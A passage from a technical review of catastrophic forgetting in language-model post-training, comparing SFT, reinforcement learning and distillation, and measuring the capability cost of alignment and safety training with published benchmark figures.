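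Two other studies found traces of old answers in the output probabilities. Three of Ruscio and colleagues' Pythia runs ended with no correct answers on the old sentiment task, because some unrelated word always had the highest probability. The models still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one for 63%, 78% and 81% of the texts. Guessing between the two would give about 50%, so the run at 63% had kept little. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. When every lesson only repeated the fact, the model could answer just 1% of the questions about earlier facts at the end of training. But where it failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact had typically kept 69% of the log-probability it gained from the original lesson.

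### When the loss becomes real

Much of this evidence comes from short fine-tuning or from models that had learned the old material very thoroughly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned for much longer. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in the text they produced, but they could still interpret those rules in a given text for orders of magnitude more steps, until that ability decayed too.

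Suppression of the unused rules and loss of the underlying representations responded differently to the learning rate, which points to different causes. Each optimiser step was roughly the size of the learning rate. If successive steps point in the same direction, the distance travelled grows in proportion to their number, so halving the learning rate doubles the time to reach a given point. If the steps are random, they partly cancel and the distance grows only with the square root of their number, so halving the learning rate quadruples the time. Suppression followed the first pattern, and the loss of representations followed the second. The slow loss of representations therefore looks like accumulated noise from training, which continues after the model has adapted to the new data.

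A small bilingual model behaved similarly. Fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French well before step 100, but French came back at once if the researchers reintroduced it at that stage. After about step 100, the model's internal representations of French deteriorated and relearning became much harder. Little can be inferred from that step count about large models, which differ in size, data and learning rate. In two Qwen2.5-Coder models, the gap between losing the behaviour and losing the representations appeared only in some cases. Still, such a gap could reconcile the findings, because Kotha and Zheng may have tested models after their behaviour had changed but before much had decayed.

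Palit and colleagues' results from OLMo 2 support the same conclusion. At step 80, the edit restored 49 of the 59 points that the model had lost. By step 400 it restored 32 of 49, so the share of the loss shown to be only hidden had fallen from about 83% to 65%. The edit is imprecise and may miss some hidden knowledge, but the loss it failed to restore grew from 10 points to 17.

A capable model can learn new material quickly, so fast relearning is evidence that something survived only when it is compared with a control. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) includes such a control, using invented facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned the correct statement of some facts. For others, it saw the same names and possible answers but never the fact that connected them. After the same training on other material, the model relearned the facts it had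 once known faster than it learned the control facts. In a secondary comparison, relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning entirely new facts. Having previously learned a wrong answer to the same question gave no detectable advantage.

An 18% saving is modest compared with the almost complete recovery in the biography experiment, but the two tests measure different things. Zheng and colleagues restored a general way of answering, which made thousands of facts accessible again at once. Zhou retrained one fact at a time and scored only the choice among eight valid answers, which excludes most of that general effect. Zhou's model had also only partly forgotten the facts. Harsher training came closer to erasing the difference, but it wrecked the model. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports similar evidence from speech models. Models that had switched to a second language relearned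 their first faster than other models learned it from scratch.

### What a study of circuits can add

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the damage in the model's circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. To find a circuit in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they gave every attention head a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the head's activity on one chemistry question is replaced by its activity on an altered version, for example with the answer options swapped. They tuned the masks so that the model would give the altered question's answer with activity replaced in as few heads as possible. The heads with high masks make up the circuit.

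"Differential circuit vulnerability" compares these masks between two training methods. A head is vulnerable if its mask is lower after SFT than after RL by more than a set margin. The researchers trained the model on science questions with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with RL. About 52% of the original circuit's 297 heads were still in the circuit after SFT, and about 68% after the further RL. The researchers suggest that SFT overwrites parts of the old circuit, while RL preserves and reuses it.

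The evidence for that is weak because the circuits are so large that they would overlap heavily by chance. The SFT circuit contains 46% of the model's attention heads, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original 297. For the RL model, the corresponding figure is 51%. The observed 52% overlap for SFT is therefore barely above chance. The paper doesn't report how well two runs of the search agree on the unchanged model, which would be the first thing to check.

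The RL model also started from the SFT model, so the comparison cannot show what RL would have done alone. If the overlap figures are sound, they count against erasure, because heads that had dropped out of the circuit came back without training on old material. But the circuits are for chemistry questions, the task the model was learning, so they do not show whether the machinery for older skills, such as coding or common-sense reasoning, was intact. The researchers say that the RL model kept more of those skills, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's as measured by KL divergence, but they give no scores. The study examined only attention heads, in one model and on one subject, so it suggests a way to look for damage more than it shows what happens to a forgotten skill.

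### Testing a particular case

A developer with the old checkpoint can usually find out whether more of the loss comes from erasure or from skills becoming harder to reach. The easiest tests are trying different prompts and checking whether the model still ranks the right answer above other plausible ones. Success shows that the skill survives, but failure shows little, as Llama 2's trouble with solved examples illustrates.

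For facts, the developer can next retrain the model briefly on half of the old material and test it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did. A general skill such as long division needs a different test, because practice on some problems also teaches the model to solve the rest. The developer can instead give the same brief training to the current model and to a checkpoint from before it first learned the skill. If both learn at the same speed, the current model's earlier learning no longer helps it.

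The same caution applies to linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to read a skill from a model's internal activity. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applied a probe to a network trained without any examples of one class. The probe still identified that class 45% of the time, presumably because features learned for other classes were useful. In networks that had learned the class and then been made to forget it, the probe identified it between 54% and 83% of the time, so only the accuracy above 45% could come from what remained of the original learning.

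Whether a skill is erased or only harder to reach determines how much old material a repair needs. In a minimal network built to reproduce their findings, Palit and colleagues rehearsed 16 of 128 old facts throughout the new training and measured recall of the rest. At the worst point, recall of the unrehearsed facts was 50%, compared with 17% without any rehearsal, so the small sample had protected much of the rest from the shared shift. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 62% versus 54% because the remaining damage was specific to each fact. If the knowledge is mostly hidden, a developer can therefore try rehearsing a small, varied sample of old examples. If individual facts have decayed, the repair has to teach each of them again or return to a checkpoint that still has them.

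## Why does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation, and when does it not?

Training a model on a task with RL usually does much less harm to its other abilities than training the same model on the same task with SFT.

*RL's Razor* fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. It also fine-tuned OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The paper measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated tests, including MMLU and a coding test, and in the robot model by having it open and close drawers.

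A model that has barely learned the new task will also have forgotten little, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the task equally well. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, kept those with the best combinations of old and new scores, and compared the methods at the same new-task score. As the new-task score rose, the old scores hardly changed under RL but fell under SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities at modest new-task scores but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy.

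SFT with a lower learning rate might narrow the gap with reinforcement learning. The lowest rate in the language-model runs was 10⁻⁵, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate can sometimes preserve a lot of the model's earlier abilities with little loss of performance on the new task.

### The nearest way to be right

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The base model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.1 and C 0.3. Training could remove C and keep A and B in their original proportions, which makes A 6/7 and B 1/7, or about 0.86 and 0.14. The divergence of the new model from the base, KL(new‖base), is then

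6/7 · ln((6/7)/0.6) + 1/7 · ln((1/7)/0.1) = ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36.

If the model instead imitates a set of examples that all give answer B, it ends up giving B with probability 1, and its divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both new models always answer correctly, but the divergence is more than six times as large for the one trained by imitation.

By this measure, the always-right model closest to the base is the one that keeps the base's right answers in their original proportions. *RL's Razor* proves that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such solution the model can represent. RL samples answers from the model itself, so it reinforces right answers in proportion to how often the model already gives them. SFT moves the model towards the answers in its examples, which the model may rarely have given before.

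Actual RL only approximates this result. The proof assumes that the model fits the reweighted answers almost exactly in each round, and that its possible outputs form a mathematical family, which those of neural networks generally don't. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, an ordinary RL step raises A's score six times as much as B's, because the model produces A six times as often. Over many steps, A can replace B. If B disappears completely, the model has lost a right answer that it used to give, even though KL(new‖base) is only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, far below the imitator's 2.30.

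### Learning from the model's own answers

RL differs from SFT in at least two ways. The model learns from its own outputs, and training also makes wrong answers less likely. *RL's Razor* tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A version of RL that ignored wrong answers behaved much like the full version, while a preference method that used fixed examples of right and wrong answers behaved much like SFT. The protection against forgetting therefore seems to come from on-policy data, meaning fresh outputs from the model being trained.

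Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with a wider set of models in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow detailed instructions, answer MMLU questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. After each kind of training, they tested the model on the other tasks, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. The SFT examples came from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss means the other scores improved on average.

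| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL learned less than SFT on the instruction task, which may account for some of its smaller losses there. But in three of the six comparisons, RL gained more than SFT and lost nothing on other tasks.

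These RL runs included a KL penalty, so Chen and colleagues repeated them without it. The balance of gains and losses stayed about the same, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. The penalty was therefore not the main protection against forgetting. A simpler form of RL that does not compare each attempt with the group's average also caused little forgetting on most tasks, though the models often learned less. It improved Llama by only 7.5 points on the arithmetic puzzles.

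They also tested how recently the model must have generated the answers it trains on. When the starting model generated answers once and then trained on the correct ones through SFT, it still forgot a lot. When Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself. Developers may therefore get most of RL's protection against forgetting without generating new answers at every step, which is the most compute-intensive part of RL.

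The explanation based on distance does not easily account for the poor result from answers generated once. A model's own correct answers keep their original proportions, 86% A and 14% B in the example, so imitating them should lead to the nearest solution. Imitation probably falls short of this because the researchers sampled only five answers per prompt from an enormous number of possible ones, and repeated SFT can push the model towards those particular texts. RL also samples few answers at a time, but samples new ones at every step.

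### Imitating another model's reasoning

Training a model on another model's answers can also weaken abilities that have nothing to do with those answers. When models from several families are trained to imitate another model's replies to ordinary chat prompts, they mostly keep their scores on MMLU and on following instructions, but some do much worse on competition mathematics, especially on problems that need long reasoning.

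Qwen models lose ability even when they imitate stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so copying a weaker teacher cannot fully explain the loss. The harm also doesn't depend mainly on how hard the examples are for the student to predict. Lists of numbers written by another model are harder to predict than chat replies, but training on them does much less damage.

A better explanation is that the student adopts a style of reasoning that it cannot use well. Earlier RL trained it to lay out and check its steps in its own way. A little training on chat replies that the student wrote before the imitation usually restores most of its mathematical ability, although those replies contain no practice on the test problems. Starting its solution with a few words it would have used before the imitation also helps. Most of the lost skill must therefore still be in the weights. However, when researchers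 trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by imitation, the same remedy restored only part of its performance.

This complicates the comparison in *RL's Razor*, which took its SFT examples for mathematics from DeepSeek R1 and for chemistry from GPT-4o. Some of the forgetting attributed to SFT may come from imitating another model's style. But this cannot explain the whole difference between RL and SFT, because Chen and colleagues also found heavy forgetting when models imitated their own earlier answers.

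### Does distance predict forgetting?

The divergences in the example are KL(new‖base), the direction also used in the proof about RL. To predict forgetting, *RL's Razor* uses the other direction, KL(base‖new), averaged over prompts from the new task. In the example this would be infinite because the new models give C zero probability, but real models never reach exactly zero. If each new model keeps a probability of 1% for every answer it has dropped, KL(base‖new) is 0.78 for the reweighted model and 3.25 for the imitator, so the reweighted model is still closer to the base.

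The researchers tested the prediction on an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. For the second task it named a digit, and any of the five digits with the correct parity counted as right. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL(base‖new) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. KL(new‖base) accounted for 93%. In the language models, KL(base‖new) accounted for 71%.

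Because the image task was simple, they could also calculate which right answers would keep the network closest to its starting point. When they used those answers as SFT examples, the network forgot less than it did under RL. This "oracle" result is good evidence that imitation need not cause more forgetting than RL if the examples are chosen well. Open-ended text has far too many possible right answers for anyone to calculate such examples.

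Changes in the weights predicted forgetting less well. Even a measure that emphasized the weights that mattered for the old task accounted for only 58% of the variation. That measure resembles the formula that multiplies squared distance by curvature, so the formula may predict forgetting poorly after long training, when the model is far from where the curvature was measured.

Other language-model results fit the distance explanation less well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between KL(base‖new) and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. After RL on the arithmetic puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B had a divergence of 70.6 and no average loss on other tasks. After SFT on its own MMLU answers, the same model diverged less, at 39.3, but lost 34.6 points.

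Comparing divergence across tasks may be unfair, because it can add up over the length of an answer and the two tasks need answers of different lengths. But even within a task, a model that diverges more can forget less. On MMLU, SFT on the larger Llama model's answers moved the 1B model further than SFT on its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), yet caused a smaller loss (28.9 points against 34.6). These estimates are noisy because each used only 100 prompts. In their circuit study, Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that RL preserved more skills while moving the outputs further. A large divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning, but a small one does not prove that the model has kept its other abilities.

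### What happens to old behaviour in theory

Models trained with RL usually forget less than models trained with SFT, although the KL divergences behind the two methods might suggest the opposite. SFT's forward divergence penalises a model for missing any of the example answers, while RL's reverse divergence lets it concentrate on a few good ones, which might be expected to make it abandon old behaviour faster.

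Chen and colleagues simulated SFT and RL with simple probability curves. When the model could form only one peak, it had to move that peak from the old behaviour to the new, and SFT caused slightly less forgetting than RL. At the same level of learning, the overlap with the old behaviour fell by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. When the model had separate peaks for the old and new behaviour, RL moved the new peak and left the old one almost unchanged, while SFT took probability away from the old peak and reduced the overlap by 0.12. A language model that has learned many skills is probably closer to the second case.

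Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove similar results for a model with two components. Write β for the share of the model's probability on old behaviour and 1 − β for the share on new behaviour. Suppose the two kinds of behaviour don't overlap and the model already represents both perfectly. If SFT uses only new examples, its remaining loss is

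ln(1/(1 − β)).

This is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0. SFT therefore reduces the old share to zero, even though the model still represents the old behaviour perfectly. This is an extreme case of a skill becoming harder to reach while remaining in the model.

For RL, they assume a target that gives old behaviour a share α. The corresponding part of the loss is

β · ln(β/α) + (1 − β) · ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)),

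which is zero when β equals α, so the old behaviour keeps its share. They also show that RL hardly distorts the old component when it lies far from the new one. For two bell curves of the same shape whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, a standard measure of overlap is exp(−δ²/8). It is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.011 at a distance of 6, and the possible distortion shrinks along with it.

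This comparison builds in much of RL's advantage, because the RL target includes old behaviour and the SFT data do not. By the paper's formulas, SFT on data with a share α of old examples would also settle at β = α. RL towards a target with no old behaviour would also have to lose that behaviour. When RL has a KL penalty, the base model helps supply the old behaviour in the target. But *RL's Razor* used no penalty, so the protection against forgetting in that case must come from the path training takes, which the two-component theory does not fully explain.

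In Chen and colleagues' simulation, RL also began to forget when the new component started far from its target. A language model would be in a comparable position if a task required answers it almost never gives. RL would then have few successes to reinforce, and the model would have to change a lot to learn the task.

### On-policy distillation

RL needs a reward, and often gives only one score for an answer of hundreds or thousands of tokens. On-policy distillation keeps the model's own outputs but replaces the reward with a teacher model. For a prompt x, the student writes an answer y. The teacher then reads that answer and, at every position t, gives its own probabilities for the next token after the student's earlier tokens, y_<t. Training reduces the loss

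L = E[ Σ_t KL(student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | x, y_<t)) ],

where E is the average over answers sampled from the student. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05. That token contributes ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3, to the estimated divergence, so training makes it less likely. Ordinary SFT shows the student how to continue a good answer, whereas here the teacher can also correct it after it has made a mistake. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) uses a different specialist for each domain.

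A separate teacher is expensive, and may not exist for a new task. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the question and an example of a good response, while the student is given only the question. The method, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems without examples and all of them with examples. The model with examples in its prompt also stayed closer to the original model than one trained on the examples through SFT, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

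In tests on chemistry, tool use and medical questions, SDFT learned more than SFT and largely preserved the model's scores on six general benchmarks. A model trained with SDFT on the three skills in sequence kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With SFT, each skill declined once training moved to the next.

SDFT also helped the model learn new facts. The training material covered natural disasters that happened after the model's original training data ended. The model answered 89% of direct questions completely correctly after SDFT, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that required it to use the facts indirectly, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT.

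SFT can even reduce performance on the task it is meant to teach. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the reasoning model Olmo 3 7B Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning. After SFT, its answers got about 29% shorter and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, accuracy rose to 43.7% and the answers got only about 9% shorter.

Training on the student's own outputs seems to matter more for these results than the direction of the divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with the reverse divergence but found that the forward divergence worked better in practice. They also found that students trained on fixed answers from the same teacher did worse than students that learned from their own outputs.

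SDFT used about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and took about four times as long. A 3-billion-parameter model learned less from SDFT than from SFT because the model could not use the examples well enough. SDFT also struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, which would require a larger change in the model's outputs.

### Detailed guidance can narrow a model

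It is still unclear whether self-distillation preserves old abilities better than RL. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the evidence from mathematical reasoning and describes two conflicting results. In one study, which trained on several tasks in turn, self-distillation learned quickly and then collapsed, while RL with a single score per answer kept more of the old abilities. In another, which trained on one task, self-distillation harmed earlier abilities less than RL did. The number of tasks may explain the difference.

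A teacher that has seen the solution also doesn't need to search for it, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which reasoning models use when they check their work or try another approach. The student learns to leave out those steps, although it won't have the solution when someone uses it. Robert and Qader cite tests in which self-distillation made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms. This conflicts with the improvement in Olmo 3 7B Think, but the tasks differed, and a medical question may need less searching and backtracking than a hard mathematics problem.

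Average accuracy can hide this narrowing. In one Qwen3 8B experiment that the review describes, self-distillation raised the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could often solve, but lost rarer solutions to others.

RL can narrow a model in a similar way, as the example with answers A and B suggests. Robert and Qader report that RL objectives based on the reverse divergence can raise single-attempt accuracy while reducing success over many attempts. Benchmarks that allow only one attempt, including most of those used to compare RL with SFT, would not detect this kind of forgetting.

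### Reinforcement learning that damages other skills

RL can also cause losses that ordinary benchmarks do detect. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on about 70,000 mathematics and image-reasoning problems, using RL with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The model's score on finding the part of an image that a sentence describes fell from 65.13 to 57.58, and its score on reading text in images fell by about one point. Its scores on the other seven tests improved, some by a lot.

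Some of the loss may come from a new habit of reasoning at length before answering. When Phan and colleagues rewarded another model for locating objects correctly, it soon shortened its reasoning on those questions from several hundred characters to almost none, which suggests the reasoning was not helping. A model trained only on reasoning problems would have had no chance to learn to skip reasoning on such questions. Asking it to answer immediately would help show whether its perception had worsened or only its way of answering.

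Phan and colleagues also report that released reasoning models often do worse than their base models at perception and faithfulness, and they cite other studies that found more hallucinations. Some of these models were trained both with RL and to imitate written reasoning, so RL alone may not explain the losses. Some scores probably reflect formatting failures too. For example, Vision-R1-7B scored zero on a multiple-choice test about diagrams, which is worse than random guessing.

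A KL penalty may not prevent such losses, because it usually compares the new and old models only on the prompts used in the current training. A model could stay close to its old behaviour on mathematics problems while changing how it describes photographs. MiMo-VL-7B, which was trained with a mix of rewards for several kinds of task, stayed close to its earlier checkpoint on perception tests. This suggests that the range of training tasks matters as well as the method.

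### Why released models show less difference

Harmon and colleagues found similar amounts of forgetting after SFT and RL in released language models. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ, which was trained with RL, forgot more than OpenThinker2, which was trained to imitate written reasoning. But OpenThinker2 started from an instruction-tuned model, so the comparison is uneven. The worst forgetting, such as OpenMath2's, did follow SFT, but the training data was narrow.

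These results can be consistent with the controlled experiments, which taught a single narrow task, the setting where SFT does the most damage. Developers of general-purpose models usually mix many kinds of SFT data, which rehearses old skills along with new ones. They also test checkpoints and can reject those with obvious regressions, so the released models do not represent every run.

The amount of training also differs between controlled studies and practice. Controlled studies compare methods at equal gains on the new task, but developers keep training for as long as the gains justify it. Suppose SFT loses 0.6 points of old ability for every point gained on a new task, and RL loses 0.2. At an equal gain of 10 points, SFT loses 6 points and RL loses 2. If a developer continues the RL run until it gains 30 points, it also loses 6.

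Released reasoning models have often been trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so comparing the base model with the final one measures the combined forgetting from both. Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice exam may also understate the damage from SFT, because Joshi and colleagues found that damage mostly in coding and other written work.

A direct test would start from one base model, apply SFT and RL to the same broad set of tasks, and measure old and new abilities throughout both runs. Ai2 has already released part of the material for such a test, in the branch of Olmo 3 that skips SFT and DPO.

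## Does alignment training make models less capable?

Whether training on human preferences or safety rules makes a model less capable, and how large this alignment tax is, depends on the comparison a tester chooses.

### Choosing the comparison

The usual method tests a model just before and just after the alignment step:

tax = score before − score after.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes the pretrained model as the starting point, while *SAVeR²* (2026) takes a reasoning model that has not yet had safety training. Scores in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) show why the starting point matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model averaged 40.8% on three reasoning tests. The reasoning model s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made from it, averaged 63.4% before safety training and 56.3% after. Safety training therefore lowered the reasoning model's average by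 7.1 points. The safety-trained model still scored more than 15 points above the Qwen model, but that difference also includes the effect of reasoning training, so only the 7.1-point drop isolates the effect of alignment.

A before-and-after test also doesn't account for what else the developer could have done with the same computing time. Suppose a model scores 60% both before and after safety training, but would have reached 63% if the developer had spent that time on more mathematics. The safety training didn't lower the score, but it left the model three points below what it could have reached. To measure the full alignment tax, a developer would train two copies of the same checkpoint with equal compute, one with the alignment data and one without, and report each ability separately. Most published studies measure only how far scores fall from before alignment training to after it.

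Outsiders can rarely compare a released model with the same model without alignment training. Many developers publish only the finished version. Even when the base model is public, the later training stages often teach reasoning, coding and safety together, so no checkpoint has the other training without the safety training. Base models are also bad at following instructions, which lowers their scores on many tests.

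The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects human preferences. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI did not compare the models' written answers, because its method of collecting them probably favoured the model that could follow instructions.

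### InstructGPT and its remedy

Askell and colleagues (2021) made some of the first measurements of the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in front of each input. They also trained models to behave as if those conversations were there, a method called context distillation. Small models got worse at predicting words and writing code, while large ones lost little and sometimes improved. Both interventions are mild, so we can't infer the effect of full RLHF from these results.

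OpenAI's InstructGPT soon showed a much larger alignment tax. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 with SFT and then RLHF, mainly on prompts like those customers sent. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter model with solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
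|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy, which was to keep training on pretraining text during RLHF. Training maximised

E[reward − β · ln(P_new/P_SFT)] + γ · E[ln P_new(pretraining text)].

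The first average is over the model's own answers and includes the usual KL penalty, measured relative to the SFT model. The second is over text from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, which doubled the training time. Human raters liked the answers about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The model's reading scores still did not recover, and its reward fell sharply. The penalty applied only to the RLHF prompts.

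RLHF also improved some abilities. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%. When pretraining text was mixed in to limit losses in other abilities, the share rose only to 69%.

### Averaging the old and new weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for remedies that don't need the pretraining data, which most developers keep private. The researchers first taught OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions. Then they had it write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined too.

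They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, using LoRA and keeping the outputs close to the old model's. Each of these reduced the tax, but also reduced the reward. The best compromise usually came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

w = (1 − α) · w_before + α · w_after.

An averaging weight α of 0 gives the old model, and 1 gives the new one. Averaging the two models worked better than replaying pretraining text when tested on common sense and translation, but not on reading comprehension. The replayed text was only about 0.03% of the original corpus, so it may have left out much of the text needed to prevent forgetting.

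Lin and colleagues then divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the old abilities. Their explanation is that early layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, which both kinds of task need. The two versions have learned partly different features, and the average can use both sets.

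They therefore gave each block its own α. To choose the values, they generated answers with the RLHF model and looked for the mixture that made those answers most likely, while holding the average α fixed. They applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, a model that others had trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate in a chat comparison judged by GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and some of the alignment tax remained. But since the chat win rate rose along with the reading and translation scores, at least part of Zephyr's lost ability was not needed for its alignment.

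### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models could lose a lot of capability in alignment training, because their best results depend on long chains of steps. Reasoning training can also weaken safety, so developers may have to add safety training afterward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, with no reasoning problems mixed in. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired harmful requests with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning written by another model.

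The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Safety data | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 58.6 | 35.4 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| | SafeChain | 58.6 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | DirectRefusal | 55.6 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |
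| | SafeChain | 55.6 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B | DirectRefusal | 49.5 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 1.2 |
| | SafeChain | 49.5 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, LIMO lost eight points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer. A loss with no gain in safety seems to be evidence against their tentative conclusion that safety and reasoning trade off unavoidably when developers train them one after the other.

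The fixed reasoning in DirectRefusal probably taught the models to stop thinking at length. That would explain why DeepSeek 32B fell to 40.4% on GPQA, the same score as the Qwen model it was built from. But s1.1-32B fell below the original Qwen model on MATH500, a set of competition problems, scoring 48.8% compared with 65.2%, so it lost more than its reasoning training had added.

DeepSeek 32B lost only one point after training on SafeChain, whose examples came from a related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar data does less harm. The evidence is weak, because the model also gained little safety and one point on this test is only two questions.

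*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests the idea more directly in five model configurations. It compares training on SafeChain's borrowed answers, training on answers the student wrote in advance, and on-policy distillation, which uses answers the student writes during training. On average, both safety and reasoning were worst with borrowed answers and best with on-policy distillation. Switching from prewritten answers to on-policy distillation raised the combined safety score by four points, and the models kept more of their reasoning ability.

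Generating fresh answers takes time, and answers saved in advance may be good enough. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which introduced the method that uses saved answers, reports that on the smallest Qwen3 model the method came close to on-policy distillation in safety and reasoning and took far less time.

Restricting the size of the update also helps. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used LoRA to train several models on refusals and tested them on four reasoning benchmarks. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and reasoned almost as well as before. A rank-one update, the smallest LoRA allows, was enough. Refusal therefore seems to require only a small change to a model, and full fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes much more than necessary.

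### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

error = Σ (share of answers in group) · |accuracy − confidence|.

If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right, its calibration error is 0.15. OpenAI found that base GPT-4 was highly calibrated on part of MMLU and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse, even though its exam scores had not fallen.

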